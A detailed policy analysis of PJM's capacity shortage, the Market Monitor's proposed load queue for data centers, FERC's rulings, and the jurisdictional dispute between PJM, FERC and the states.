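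Slow growth in supply also contributed to the shortage. *Grid Under Pressure*, by the consultancy Charles River Associates, lists plant retirements and limited new entry alongside load growth. The 2026/2027 auction secured 2,668 MW of new and upgraded capacity, more than twice as much as the next two auctions combined, according to Power Magazine. But PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) shows that the total capacity owners offered for 2026/2027 fell by 500 MW, so existing plants must have contributed about 3,200 MW less than the year before. One reason was that average accreditation fell from 79.69% to 76.99% of rated output, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025).

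On this view, the auctions worked as intended, because demand grew faster than supply and the price rose, giving owners a reason to build plants and keep old ones open. The Monitor calls this description "misleading" because the shortage is "not the result of organic load growth", in the words of a report quoted in Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*. The Monitor argues that data center growth is unprecedented in size and so uncertain that PJM should treat it differently.

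The word "organic" does little to support this argument, since a megawatt of any other new demand raises the price just as much. The uncertainty of data center demand is a better reason to treat it differently. Nearly all the cost attributed to data centers for 2027/2028 comes from demand that was only forecast, and other customers may have to pay for capacity even if some of the projects never open. Another reason is that a data center can be ready years before a new gas plant.

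The Monitor's method probably overstates the total over several years, because lower prices would have reduced supply. After the high price in the 2025/2026 auction, the owners of 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 MW withdrew their plans to retire them, according to the American Public Power Association. Some of these units would probably have closed if prices had stayed low. The Monitor itself wrote in 2024 that surplus plants can be expected to retire if they don't earn enough. But its figures also leave out energy and transmission costs, so the full cost of data centers could be higher or lower than $29.4 billion.

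### Who should pay

Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants. Monitoring Analytics calls this a "massive wealth transfer" from customers. Data centers also pay the higher price, and they don't receive the extra money.

Data centers made up about 10% of forecast peak demand for 2027/2028. If they all opened on schedule and paid in proportion to their demand, they would pay about $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion bill. Data centers added $6.5 billion to that bill, so other customers would still pay about $4.8 billion more than they would have without them. If none of the forecast data center growth arrived, other customers would have to pay nearly all of the $6.5 billion.

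The Monitor wants data centers to bear both the cost and the risk. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026) recommended taking their forecast demand out of the regular auctions. Data centers that did not bring their own new generation would buy 15-year capacity in a separate auction. They would contract directly with the owners of new plants, so that neither PJM nor a utility would cover the cost if a data center failed. The Monitor argues that other customers should not be "a free source of insurance for data centers".

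This would protect existing customers from most of the price increase, but it would give them first claim on the existing plants. A factory or housing development that opened next year would share in that supply, while a data center that opened the same day would have to pay for new plants. The only apparent reason to treat them differently is that data centers are adding much more demand, and that demand is less certain.

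Lower prices in the regular auctions could also lead some older plants to close. PJM raised a related concern in 2024, when it warned against holding down the price signal "at the very time that new capacity is needed". So far, high prices have led to little new capacity, which supports the Monitor's description of a wealth transfer. But the high prices began only in July 2024, and a gas plant ordered then might not be running until 2028.

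## How a waiting line for data centers would work

Under the Monitor's proposal, a new data center would connect once the grid had enough transmission and capacity to serve it, or sooner if it brought a new power plant. In July 2025 the Monitor suggested that developers build their own plants. By August it wanted to require this, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Need Own Power Supply, US Grid Watchdog Says* (2025). The Monitor presented the details to PJM's members in October, during the talks on large loads that ended without agreement.

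### Two ways onto the grid

Monitoring Analytics' memo *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025) describes the ordinary route, in which a data center joins the load queue and PJM tests separately for transmission and capacity. A data center that fails either test stays in the queue until somebody builds the missing transmission or capacity.

The capacity test would be the bigger change, because data centers can now connect even if the auction falls short.

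A data center might also have to wait because of its location. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) shows that Dominion's territory in Virginia and ComEd's in northern Illinois cannot import all the power they would need in certain emergencies. ComEd's import limit fell by 68% in one year, which PJM attributes to growth in demand, particularly from data centers, and to changes outside its region. A new data center near Chicago could therefore have to wait even if PJM as a whole had spare capacity.

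A data center could connect sooner by contracting with a developer to build a power plant. Monitoring Analytics' slides, *IMM CIFP Large Load Additions (LLA) Proposal* (2025), list the conditions. The plant must never have sold capacity in a PJM auction, and it can't be limited to running for only a certain number of hours. It needs enough accredited capacity to cover the data center's demand plus a reserve margin, and the grid must be able to deliver its power to the data center. In return, PJM would study the plant and the data center on an expedited schedule and let them connect when both were ready.

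The data center would still be an ordinary customer of the grid. Its power plant would sell capacity in PJM's auctions, and its demand would count toward the amount PJM has to buy. Since supply and demand would rise together, other customers' prices should change little.

The Monitor argues that if the data center never opened, the grid would be better off because it would have an extra plant. This is true if the plant is already running, but if the data center pulled out earlier, the developer might well cancel the plant too, which would leave other customers about where they started.

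### A 500 MW data center

PJM publishes the amount of accredited capacity it needs for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. For 2029/2030, the delivery year covered by the December 2026 auction, this is 0.9232 MW. Rocha-Garrido (2026) showed PJM's members the calculation in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*. The target reserve margin is 20.4%, so each megawatt of peak demand requires 1.204 MW of rated capacity. PJM credits the average plant with 76.68% of its rating, so this equals 1.204 × 0.7668 = 0.9232 MW of accredited capacity.

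A data center with a peak demand of 500 MW therefore needs 500 × 0.9232 = 461.6 MW of accredited capacity. The size of the plant required is this figure divided by the credit for that type of plant in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. An efficient combined-cycle gas plant gets 75%, so it would have to be rated at about 615 MW. The table also shows the previous delivery year, when the data center would have needed 470 MW of accredited capacity.

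| Type of plant | Credit, 2028/2029 | MW to build | Credit, 2029/2030 | MW to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 490 | 96% | 481 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 78% | 603 | 75% | 615 |
| Simple gas turbine | 67% | 702 | 59% | 782 |
| 10-hour battery | 78% | 603 | 76% | 607 |
| 4-hour battery | 59% | 797 | 57% | 810 |
| Solar with tracking panels | 10% | 4,701 | 7% | 6,594 |

The solar farm would be more than a quarter the size of all the tracking solar PJM assumes the region will have in 2029/2030. It would also fail the Monitor's other conditions, because the Monitor calls for generation that matches the data center's energy needs in every hour of the year. The 4-hour battery would fail too, because a full charge of 3,240 megawatt-hours would run the data center for only about six and a half hours. A large combination of solar, wind and batteries might qualify, since elsewhere in the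 memo the Monitor asks only for a plant "reasonably matched" to the data center's use.

The Monitor did not give a formula for "plus reserve margin," but the better reading is probably to apply PJM's ratio of 0.9232, which already includes the margin, to the 500 MW. Adding 20.4% to the 500 MW instead would require 602 MW of accredited capacity, or an 803 MW combined-cycle plant. That would count plant breakdowns twice, once in the margin and again in the accreditation.

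A plant that is large enough one year may be too small the next if PJM lowers its capacity credit. PJM cut the credit for simple gas turbines from 67% to 59%, mainly because it now expects a larger share of shortage risk in winter. A developer who had built 702 MW of turbines to meet the 2028/2029 requirement would be short about 47 MW of accredited capacity a year later. Credits can change much more over a longer period. In PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings*, the credit for onshore wind falls from a peak of 41% in 2031/2032 to 18% by 2042/2043. The Monitor did not specify whether a data center would have to add plants as its credit fell.

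### Who would wait, and for how long

The July 2026 auction shows roughly how much data center demand a queue would hold back. PJM's forecast for 2028/2029 included 16,436 MW of data center growth, and the region was 6,831 MW short of accredited capacity. At that year's ratio of 0.9401, the shortage equals about 7,270 MW of data center demand. With a queue, PJM could connect the other 9,170 MW or so without missing its target. This assumes that the forecast is right and that the same plants would be available. Transmission limits could hold back more demand.

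A queue would not necessarily stop every data center without its own power plant, but somebody would have to decide which ones could use the existing supply. The memo is inconsistent about whether any of them could. In one passage, only data centers that want an expedited connection have to bring new generation, but in another the Monitor recommends requiring it of all new data centers. In the complaint, the Monitor asked FERC only for a rule that data centers wait until PJM can serve them reliably.

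The complaint has no rule for the order of the line. PJM could copy its queue for power plants, in which developers must put up money and show that they control a site. *David Gardiner & Associates CIFP Package Proposal* (Patel and Dixon, 2025) suggested a load queue that gives priority to data centers that reduce their demand, for example by reusing heat. PJM would also have to decide whether small projects could pass large ones. If 300 MW were available and the first project in line needed 1,000 MW, a strict order would leave the 300 MW unused while a 200 MW project waited.

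The complaint also does not specify how large a data center must be to join the queue. The US Energy Department used a 20 MW threshold in its October 2025 proposal for national rules on connecting large loads, according to the law firm White & Case. Any threshold would give developers a reason to stay just below it or to split one campus into several applications.

Projects that already have agreements with a utility are a harder problem. Their developers may have bought land and begun construction. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asked FERC in December 2025 to exempt projects in advanced development from the national rules, according to White & Case's *Summary of FERC Meeting Agenda for June 2026* (2026). In PJM's own talks, the *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA* (2025) from the coalition, several governors and the utility company Exelon treated a signed service agreement as evidence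 that a project belongs in the forecast. If the Monitor's queue exempted every project with an agreement, it might hold back far less than 7,270 MW. If it exempted none, PJM would override commitments utilities had made under state rules.

The wait could last well into the 2030s for a data center that depends on a new gas plant. ACP's *The Cost of No New Clean Power in PJM* (2026) estimates that new gas plants typically take five to seven years. ACP represents clean power companies, which compete with gas, but PJM's own figures are similar. According to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026), PJM began studying a group of 617 proposed power projects on September 28, 2026, and expects the study to take one to two years. If a gas plant in the group then took the 44 months that PJM considers typical, it would open between mid-2031 and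 mid-2032. Its developer could save some time by ordering equipment before the study ended.

Batteries could shorten the wait. *Outlook for Energy Storage in PJM* (2025), by the consultancy Brattle, forecasts little new gas capacity through 2030 and says developers can bring storage into service much faster. Storage accounts for 265 of the 617 projects, more than any other type. A battery would add accredited capacity to the region and so help data centers in the ordinary queue, though a battery alone would not qualify a data center for the Monitor's fast route.

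The best option for a developer in a hurry might be one of the many projects that PJM has approved but nobody has built. The Monitor would count such a project as new if it had never sold capacity in an auction. ACP estimates that clean energy projects in advanced stages can start operating within one to two years. But some of these projects might have been built without the data center's money, in which case the rule would add less supply than it appeared to.

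### Why the plant has to be new

A data center company could get a power plant much sooner by buying an existing one. For other customers, this would be no better than connecting the data center without a plant, because the region would have the same amount of generation and more demand.

The Monitor made this argument to FERC in May 2026, when MARA Holdings, a Bitcoin mining company expanding into data centers, wanted to buy the Long Ridge gas plant in Hannibal, Ohio. The 522 MW plant opened in 2021. MARA had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, including assumed debt, for the plant and 1,600 acres of land. The Monitor urged FERC not to approve the purchase unless MARA committed to keep the plant's capacity and energy in PJM's markets, Utility Dive reported.

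Combined-cycle gas plants receive a 75% credit, so Long Ridge would provide about 392 MW of accredited capacity, enough for a data center of about 424 MW. Adding such a data center would increase PJM's shortage by the same amount whether or not it connected to the grid. If MARA took the plant out of the market to supply the data center, PJM would lose 392 MW of supply, and if the plant stayed in the market and the data center connected to the grid, PJM would need 392 MW more.

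MARA said it would keep selling Long Ridge's power into PJM's markets. Its chief executive, Fred Thiel, told analysts that the company would pair any new data centers at the site with new generation, roughly as the Monitor's rule would require. But the planned generation might not be enough. MARA expected to add 400 MW by 2030 and said the site could support 600 MW of data center demand. If the new plants were combined-cycle gas, they would have 300 MW of accredited capacity, enough for a data center of only about 325 MW. Thiel also said MARA aimed to "dynamically allocate that power to maximize returns", which helps explain why the Monitor wanted a binding commitment.

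The Monitor objected to similar deals, including GenOn's sale of a 216 MW plant in Maryland to the data center developer TeraWulf. In a case involving the Lee County and Tait plants, it argued that moving plants out of the market to serve data centers is a form of withholding, Utility Dive reported. Withholding means keeping supply off the market, which raises the price that an owner's other plants receive.

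The requirement for new plants is easy to check, but it excludes some projects that would help. If a data center paid to keep an old plant open, the region would have more capacity than if the plant closed, but the plant would not count because it had already sold capacity in an auction. A data center's promise to use less power in emergencies would not count either. The Monitor argued that such a promise is worth less than a plant unless the data center accepts interruption whenever other customers need the capacity they paid for. It warned that these interruptions could be frequent because the forecast includes about 30,000 MW of new data centers.

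### From a queue to a separate purchase

By July 2026, four months after FERC denied the complaint, the Monitor was promoting its plan for 15-year contracts and a separate backstop auction. If a data center had no contract for new generation, its electricity supplier would have to buy capacity for it in that auction, according to BTW Media.

A separate auction deals mainly with who buys the capacity and who bears the risk. Unlike a queue, it does not by itself keep a data center off the grid until there is enough supply. If the data center opened in 2028 and its new gas plant in 2031, the region would still be short of capacity for three years.

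PJM did not adopt the Monitor's plan, but it made similar proposals. On July 31 it proposed its own backstop procurement. On August 13, according to the American Public Power Association, it proposed to exclude new large loads without their own supply when calculating how much capacity to buy, starting with the auction for 2029/2030. PJM would have let these data centers connect, rather than keeping them in a queue, and reduced their power first in a shortage.

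Neither plan was in place by the fall. FERC approved only part of the backstop procurement because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the procurement just as it was due to start accepting offers on September 30 (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, FERC rejected most of the August plan. The data centers therefore remained in the forecast for the December auction.

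On November 12, the Monitor published a report calling for PJM to postpone that auction, according to a Utility Dive article quoted in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Miller, 2026). State ratepayer advocates also asked PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast. On November 27, the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the request to FERC. According to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026), they argued that PJM's rules wrongly require it to buy capacity for data centers that may never open.

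PJM kept the auction on schedule. According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM and its board said it should go ahead because price limits were already in place and a delay would cause disruption. The auction was due to run from December 9 to December 15, and FERC had not ruled on the request to delay it by December 7.

The price limits only partly address the advocates' concerns. In this auction, the price can range from $181.91 to $337.83 per megawatt-day. If PJM bought the same amount of capacity as in July, it would cost about $7.9 billion more over the year at the maximum price than at the minimum.

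If PJM took data centers out of the forecast and they connected anyway, it would have to find capacity for them somewhere else, and its backstop procurement was already late. But keeping them in the forecast might not secure much more capacity, since PJM bought nearly everything on offer in July.

### The "mega queue"

On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan it calls Fast Energization. Critics call it a "mega queue" because PJM would study power plants, transmission upgrades and large loads together instead of in separate processes.

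PJM says the new process would take one year instead of two. It would begin with quick rounds of analysis so developers could see early whether their projects were worth pursuing. Those who continued would face stricter and earlier financial and readiness requirements. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), PJM would also publish the cost of the transmission upgrades that data centers need, so that states could charge data centers for them.

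Data centers would have to wait for the study, but the plan as PJM describes it has no equivalent of the Monitor's capacity test. Its new services for large loads concern transmission. One is an interim service for data centers willing to limit their grid use while the necessary upgrades are built. A data center could therefore complete the process and connect while the region was still short of power plants.

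Like the Monitor's fast route, the plan would have PJM study a data center and its power plant at the same time. This could help developers who bring their own generation, although a faster study wouldn't shorten the wait for turbines or permits.

The Data Center Coalition told PJM's board in October that a combined process could lengthen delays for both data centers and power plants, according to a Reuters report quoted by Isabel Miller. John Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, made the same prediction on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association. A combined study could cause delays if a change to one large project forced PJM to redo its work on others. PJM is relying on the stricter entry requirements to keep out projects that are likely to drop out. It asked FERC to rule on the plan within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

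## Whether PJM may refuse a connection, and how states divided

A load queue can work only if PJM has the power to tell a utility that a new data center must wait. The Monitor argued that PJM already has this power. Consumer advocates from five states agreed, while the Organization of PJM States (OPSI) objected that the decision belongs to the states. PJM denied all of the Monitor's allegations but did not say whether it could refuse to connect a data center. Its reply dealt mainly with procedure and left the "jurisdictional boundaries" to FERC's national rulemaking.

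### How the Monitor derived the power

Monitoring Analytics started from its definition of reliable service, which requires adequate transmission, enough capacity and a reserve margin. The Monitor did not take this definition from PJM's tariff. It wrote that reliable service "should be clearly and explicitly defined" in this way, which suggests that the current rules don't do so. Because all customers share the same capacity, a shortage would leave a hospital that connected fifty years ago without reliable service under this definition, as well as a new data center. The Monitor put existing customers first, arguing that PJM may not add service that it cannot reliably provide "while meeting its obligations to existing customers".

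The Monitor relied mainly on two contracts to describe PJM's responsibilities. The Reliability Assurance Agreement contains the rules on how much capacity the region needs. The Operating Agreement contains the rules for planning transmission and requires PJM to follow the grid reliability standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Monitor quoted no passage from either contract about refusing to connect a customer.

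It also cited PJM's duty to provide enough generation to maintain operating reserves. Unlike the reserve margin, operating reserves are plants standing ready on a particular day, and in an emergency PJM can preserve them by cutting off some customers. The duty to maintain them does not govern which customers PJM connects.

Order No. 2000, in which FERC defined what a regional grid operator must be able to do, gives the Monitor better support. It requires the operator to have "sole authority" to approve or deny requests for transmission service, and authority to "review and approve requests for new interconnections".

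The Monitor can draw only a limited conclusion from this passage. The word "sole" means that the regional operator, rather than the utilities that own the lines, makes decisions about transmission, but the passage does not list the grounds for a refusal. An operator could have the exclusive right to decide requests and still have to grant every one that meets the conditions in its tariff.

It is also unclear whether a new data center requires a request for transmission service. In its June 2026 order, FERC explained that a customer seeking new transmission service submits a request to PJM. A utility that already has network service, which lets it supply its customers over PJM's lines, instead notifies PJM of the additional demand and amends its service agreement. PJM therefore receives only a notice when a data center buys power through such a utility, and the Monitor did not explain how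 PJM would deny a notice.

When a request goes through PJM's formal study, PJM checks whether the transmission system can handle it, which upgrades it needs, what they would cost and when the customer could connect. The customer pays for upgrades that nobody else would have needed. PJM can already make some customers wait for transmission, but the study does not test whether the region has enough power plants. The Monitor therefore has a reasonable case that PJM may apply a transmission test, but a much weaker case that it may apply a capacity test.

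Last, the Monitor argued that no rule authorizes PJM to add service that it "knows or should know" to be unreliable. Opponents can make the same kind of argument, because PJM must provide service on the terms in its tariff and the Monitor cited no rule that expressly authorizes PJM to refuse a customer because capacity is short.

### A power PJM has, or one it should get

If the Monitor is right about the current rules, PJM could start a queue without changing its tariff, and FERC would only have to confirm that PJM may do so. As a fallback, the Monitor argued that PJM needed more explicit rules even if this reading was wrong.

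The fallback claim, which does not depend on Order No. 2000, is that PJM's tariff is unjust and unreasonable without a power to refuse connections. If FERC agreed, it would have to set a replacement rule. As evidence of harm, the Monitor gave FERC detailed estimates of how much data centers had added to capacity costs. It gave much less help with the replacement rule, because it offered no draft tariff language.

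The main claim and the fallback are hard to reconcile, because the tariff is at most unclear if PJM already has the power, and PJM cannot be at fault for failing to use a power it lacks. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and the Joint Consumer Advocates did so openly. They wrote that either PJM's governing documents give it the power and PJM must use it, or the documents do not set out clear terms. They considered the result unjust and unreasonable either way.

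The fallback claim is stronger because FERC can approve a new tariff provision without finding a basis for it in an old order. The first claim relies on an order from about 25 years ago that does not mention capacity shortages, which is weak support for such a large power. But FERC cannot use a tariff to grant powers that the Federal Power Act reserves to the states, so the fallback claim depends on how the law divides federal and state authority.

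### The consumer advocates' argument that somebody must be able to refuse

In comments filed on December 15, 2025, consumer advocates told FERC that PJM "can and must say 'no'" to data centers until there is enough capacity to serve them. The advocates included the public offices that represent utility customers in Pennsylvania, Maryland, Delaware and Ohio, the Illinois attorney general, and the Citizens Utility Board, a ratepayer organization established by Illinois law.

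The advocates argued that a power to approve implies a power to refuse, since otherwise PJM's approval would be "a mere rubber stamp". This helps with a weakness in Order No. 2000, which mentions denying transmission service but not interconnections. The inference is hard to dispute linguistically, but it doesn't establish that PJM may refuse for any reason. A building inspector can reject a house with faulty wiring but can't reject a sound one because the local school is full. The advocates still had to show that a shortage of capacity is a valid reason for PJM to refuse.

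They relied partly on BAL-502-RF-03, a regional standard from ReliabilityFirst, the organization to which NERC delegates responsibility for PJM's region. Under the standard, planners assess whether the region has enough capacity to meet the target of one day in ten years. FERC made clear in a 2011 order that the standard does not require anyone to build or invest in power plants or transmission lines.

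The advocates argued that refusing a data center would respect this limit, because it would not force anyone to build anything, and that it would preserve the capacity PJM had already bought for existing customers. A refusal would be compatible with the standard, but the standard does not require one. A planner can comply by calculating how much capacity the region needs and reporting any shortfall. RTO Insider reported that FERC took a similar view of NERC's standards when it denied the complaint, concluding that PJM has to identify a shortfall but does not have to eliminate it.

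The Federal Power Act's section on reliability standards also does not authorize FERC to order new generation or to enforce standards for adequate supply. The advocates therefore needed another basis for PJM's power to refuse a connection.

The Joint Consumer Advocates argued that only PJM could protect the whole region. A state regulates the utility that wants to serve a data center, but it does not consistently consider the effects on other states. In many PJM states, the local utility is not responsible for generating power, so the state relies on PJM to secure capacity. The advocates argued that there is an impermissible "gap" in regulation if neither the state nor PJM can refuse a data center to protect the regional grid.

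The advocates based this argument on *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, a 2016 Supreme Court case. FERC had set rules for how wholesale markets pay customers who reduce their electricity use. Power producers objected that the rules regulated retail sales, which the law leaves to the states, but the Court upheld the rules. The advocates cited the decision for the principle that electricity regulation has no "no man's land". They also cited its holding that a federal rule can lawfully affect retail sales, "even substantially". By the same reasoning, they argued, PJM could give a utility a qualified refusal because it would be regulating the utility's use of the regional grid, even though the refusal would affect the utility's sale to a data center.

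EPSA supports the Monitor's fallback claim that FERC has authority to approve a queue, but does little for its main claim that PJM has authority to run one today. The Court decided whether FERC had jurisdiction, and a regulator can have jurisdiction over a matter without having written any rule about it.

Even for the fallback, the comparison with EPSA is imperfect. FERC's rules in that case let state regulators bar their customers from taking part. A queue could not easily offer states the same choice, because a state that wanted more data centers would opt out and the regional shortage would continue. Customers in EPSA could also decline the payments and keep buying as much power as before, while a data center in the Monitor's queue could not buy power from the grid until PJM let it connect.

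The gap may also be narrower than the advocates suggested. They acknowledged in a footnote that a state can regulate large loads' requests to connect to its local utilities in order to ensure resource adequacy "at the state level". Virginia could therefore make its own data centers wait, but not Ohio's. If it acted alone, it would give up investment while sharing the benefit of a smaller shortage with the whole region.

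The advocates cited testimony that large loads had requested 80 MW from ComEd, the utility in northern Illinois, in 2019 and 8,272 MW in 2025. The 2025 figure exceeds the PJM region's shortfall in either of the last two auctions, although some of those requests may never become data centers.

### The states' case against a regional queue

OPSI called the Monitor's remedy "legally impermissible and practically suboptimal". Its legal argument rests on section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act, which generally leaves power plants, local distribution lines and retail sales to the states. OPSI argued that the states therefore decide what service a utility must give a data center, and that FERC cannot give PJM "carte blanche" to override them.

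If an Ohio utility agreed to serve a 300 MW data center under a tariff the state commission had approved, state law would oblige it to provide the service. If PJM then put the data center in a queue, the utility could not comply with both state law and the queue. OPSI expected a regional queue to cause such conflicts because it would cover 14 jurisdictions with different policies. There would be more conflicts if the queue applied to customers as small as 5 MW, a possibility OPSI raised.

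Such conflicts show that a queue would be disruptive, but not that it would be illegal, because a valid federal tariff generally prevails over a state rule that contradicts it. The legal question is whether a queue based on capacity falls within federal authority.

FERC answered part of this question in its June 2026 order. It claimed exclusive authority over how PJM and the utilities study transmission service for large loads, including whether they can provide the service and what upgrades they would need. States still control the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of data centers. White & Case wrote that FERC issued orders on large loads to six regional grid operators at the same meeting, so the division is not unique to PJM.

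The June order also covers cases in which a utility only reports growing demand from large loads. At least on the question of FERC's jurisdiction, this weakens the objection that a utility's notice to PJM is not a request for transmission service.

The order is hard to reconcile with OPSI's position that any additional PJM review before a large load connects would interfere with the states. But the order concerns transmission, and it does not settle whether PJM may keep a data center from connecting when the lines are adequate but there are too few power plants. FERC wrote that it did not need to "comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of connecting large loads.

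States and companies had disputed the same boundary in FERC's case on data centers located at power plants. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, several parties argued that parts of these arrangements were outside FERC's authority. FERC nevertheless found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for such arrangements. FERC issued that decision on December 18, 2025, the same day OPSI filed its answer to the Monitor's complaint.

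OPSI also objected on practical grounds, because it preferred another way to protect existing customers. It wanted electricity suppliers to have incentives to add generation, storage or demand reductions to match new large loads. Suppliers and local utilities would have to curtail those loads before other customers, in accordance with state law. OPSI and the Monitor agreed that data centers should bear more of the risk of a shortage, but disagreed about whether PJM should manage that risk by keeping data centers off the grid.

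### How the states divided

OPSI's answer to the complaint objected to the Monitor's remedy. Nine of its 14 member commissions supported the answer, and the other five abstained.

| Jurisdiction | Commission's vote on OPSI's answer | Joined the advocates supporting the Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, Maryland | In favor | Consumer advocate |
| Ohio, Pennsylvania | Abstained | Consumer advocate |
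| Illinois | Abstained | Attorney general and Citizens Utility Board |
| Virginia, West Virginia | Abstained | None |
| New Jersey, Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan, North Carolina, Tennessee, Washington, D.C. | In favor | None |

OPSI did not report why the five commissions abstained, but three of them regulate places where data centers are adding a lot of demand. Virginia has Data Center Alley. AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak, and ComEd's latest request to PJM included an increase of 11 GW by 2040, according to comments that FERC cited. OPSI therefore defended state authority without the votes of several commissions that a queue would probably have affected most.

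Delaware and Maryland each had one public body on either side. Such a split is understandable because a utility commission would lose some authority to PJM under a queue, while a consumer advocate represents customers who pay for capacity and suffer when it runs short.

New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities supported OPSI's answer but told FERC that state oversight alone would not be enough. According to RTO Insider, the board argued that large loads can affect costs and reliability across the region. These positions are compatible because a state can want regional rules for data centers without wanting PJM to decide when each one may connect.

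New Jersey's concern about costs has a clear basis in how PJM divides the cost of transmission. When PJM approves a large regional line for reliability, it divides half the cost among all its utility zones according to their share of peak demand. It assigns the other half to the zones whose customers are expected to use the line. If a line costs $1 billion, a zone with 6% of peak demand pays $30 million of the first half, even if data centers in another state created the need for the line. Buckeye Power, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

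New Jersey's commission can protect its customers from the cost of a data center in New Jersey, but it has no control over Virginia's decisions. This is the best reason for giving a regional body some role. It does not show that the body needs the power to refuse connections, because PJM could instead charge data centers for the lines they make necessary.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro agreed with the Monitor that PJM had no process for managing the growth of large loads while prices rose and reliability declined. But he opposed "rationing" connections, RTO Insider reported, and wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster and encourage large loads to accept curtailment. The region's 13 governors likewise asked PJM to buy new capacity in the principles they issued in January 2026, which did not include a load queue.

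Shapiro's preference would let Pennsylvania attract data centers sooner, but it depends on new capacity arriving quickly or on curtailment working. The Monitor doubted that PJM could enforce curtailment.

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, two environmental groups, also agreed that large loads threatened reliability and affordability. But they objected to the complaint, arguing that the relief it sought was too vague, would intrude on state authority, and could hinder PJM's efforts to keep data centers' costs from shifting to other customers. They wanted FERC to deal with the problem in cases it already had open, including its national rulemaking and a complaint by Ohio's consumer advocate about the cost of local transmission projects.

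Their point about vagueness has held up well. When FERC considered what PJM's tariff should contain for transmission service alone, it proposed defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. It also raised the need for application fees, financial commitments that increase during the study, disclosure of duplicate requests and a deadline of 60 to 90 days. A capacity queue would need most of these rules as well as a way to allocate scarce supply. The Monitor had asked FERC to direct PJM to write the queue's rules but had not specified what they should be.

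### What is a legal question, and what FERC left open

FERC has not clearly answered whether PJM may refuse to connect a data center under its current rules. PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026) records that the Monitor failed to meet its burden of proof under section 206, but that does not establish that PJM has no power to refuse. FERC's reading of the NERC standards does undercut the stronger claim that PJM must refuse whenever capacity is short.

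Judging by the complaint, PJM probably has no general power to refuse a data center for lack of capacity. If it did, its tariff would probably contain a test for using that power and a procedure for customers to challenge the result, but the Monitor pointed to neither. PJM's existing studies provide a firmer basis for its power to delay a connection until the necessary transmission is ready.

The Monitor has a stronger legal case that FERC could approve a new authority of this kind. In June 2026, FERC accepted a new service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in part of the central United States. A large load there can use interruptible service for up to seven years while its supplier secures enough generation or completes the transmission upgrades needed for long-term firm service. Under these federal rules, a data center may therefore have to wait for power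 plants before it gets firm service.

The Southwest Power Pool's rules let a data center connect while it waits, but the Monitor's queue would not. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan partly on grounds of state jurisdiction, even though the plan would have let data centers connect. A rule that kept them off the grid could face at least as much resistance from the states.

Shapiro's objection to rationing and OPSI's preference for incentives and local curtailment are matters of policy. The argument that costs cross state lines is mostly policy too. It shows why a regional decision would be useful, but Congress may still have left the decision to the states. FERC could deny the complaint without choosing the best of these approaches. More than one set of rules can be just and reasonable, so the Monitor had to prove that PJM's existing rules were unlawful, and evidence that a queue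 would work better was not enough.

PJM could get a clearer answer by proposing a capacity test itself under section 205. It would then have to show that the test was just and reasonable, without first proving its current tariff unjust or unreasonable. Neither of the large-load plans PJM proposed in August and November 2026 included such a test.

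## How utilities, power producers and data center companies responded

Power companies and data center companies both opposed the complaint. RTO Insider reported protests from the power producers Constellation Energy and Talen Energy, the utility company FirstEnergy, and the Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group. The Data Center Coalition and the PJM Power Providers Group jointly asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. They filed on December 5, 2025, ten days after the Monitor filed its complaint, according to Global Transmission's *PJM others challenge large load interconnection filings at FERC*.

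The coalition's members own, operate or lease large data centers, according to its presentation *Data Centers as Large Loads* (2025). It had already criticized PJM's own first plan, from August 2025, which would have connected new data centers over 50 MW without capacity and curtailed them first. Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned* quotes the coalition as saying the plan "exceeds PJM's jurisdiction" and names Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies the coalition represents.

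### The objections

The protesters mainly argued that the Monitor had not shown PJM to be failing any reliability standard, according to RTO Insider. This was hard to dispute in early December 2025, because PJM calculated that the region had slightly more capacity than it needed for 2026/2027. PJM announced a shortfall on December 17, but this did not breach the standards, since they don't require PJM to close a gap.

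The Monitor was more concerned with what PJM would do next. It told FERC that PJM was considering rules that would let data centers connect even if there was not enough capacity and transmission for them. PJM had not yet adopted such rules, so the complaint looked premature. But the protesters' point does not refute the Monitor's fallback claim, because a tariff can be unjust and unreasonable without breaching a reliability standard, for example by letting one group of customers impose large costs on another. FERC eventually found that the Monitor had proved neither claim.

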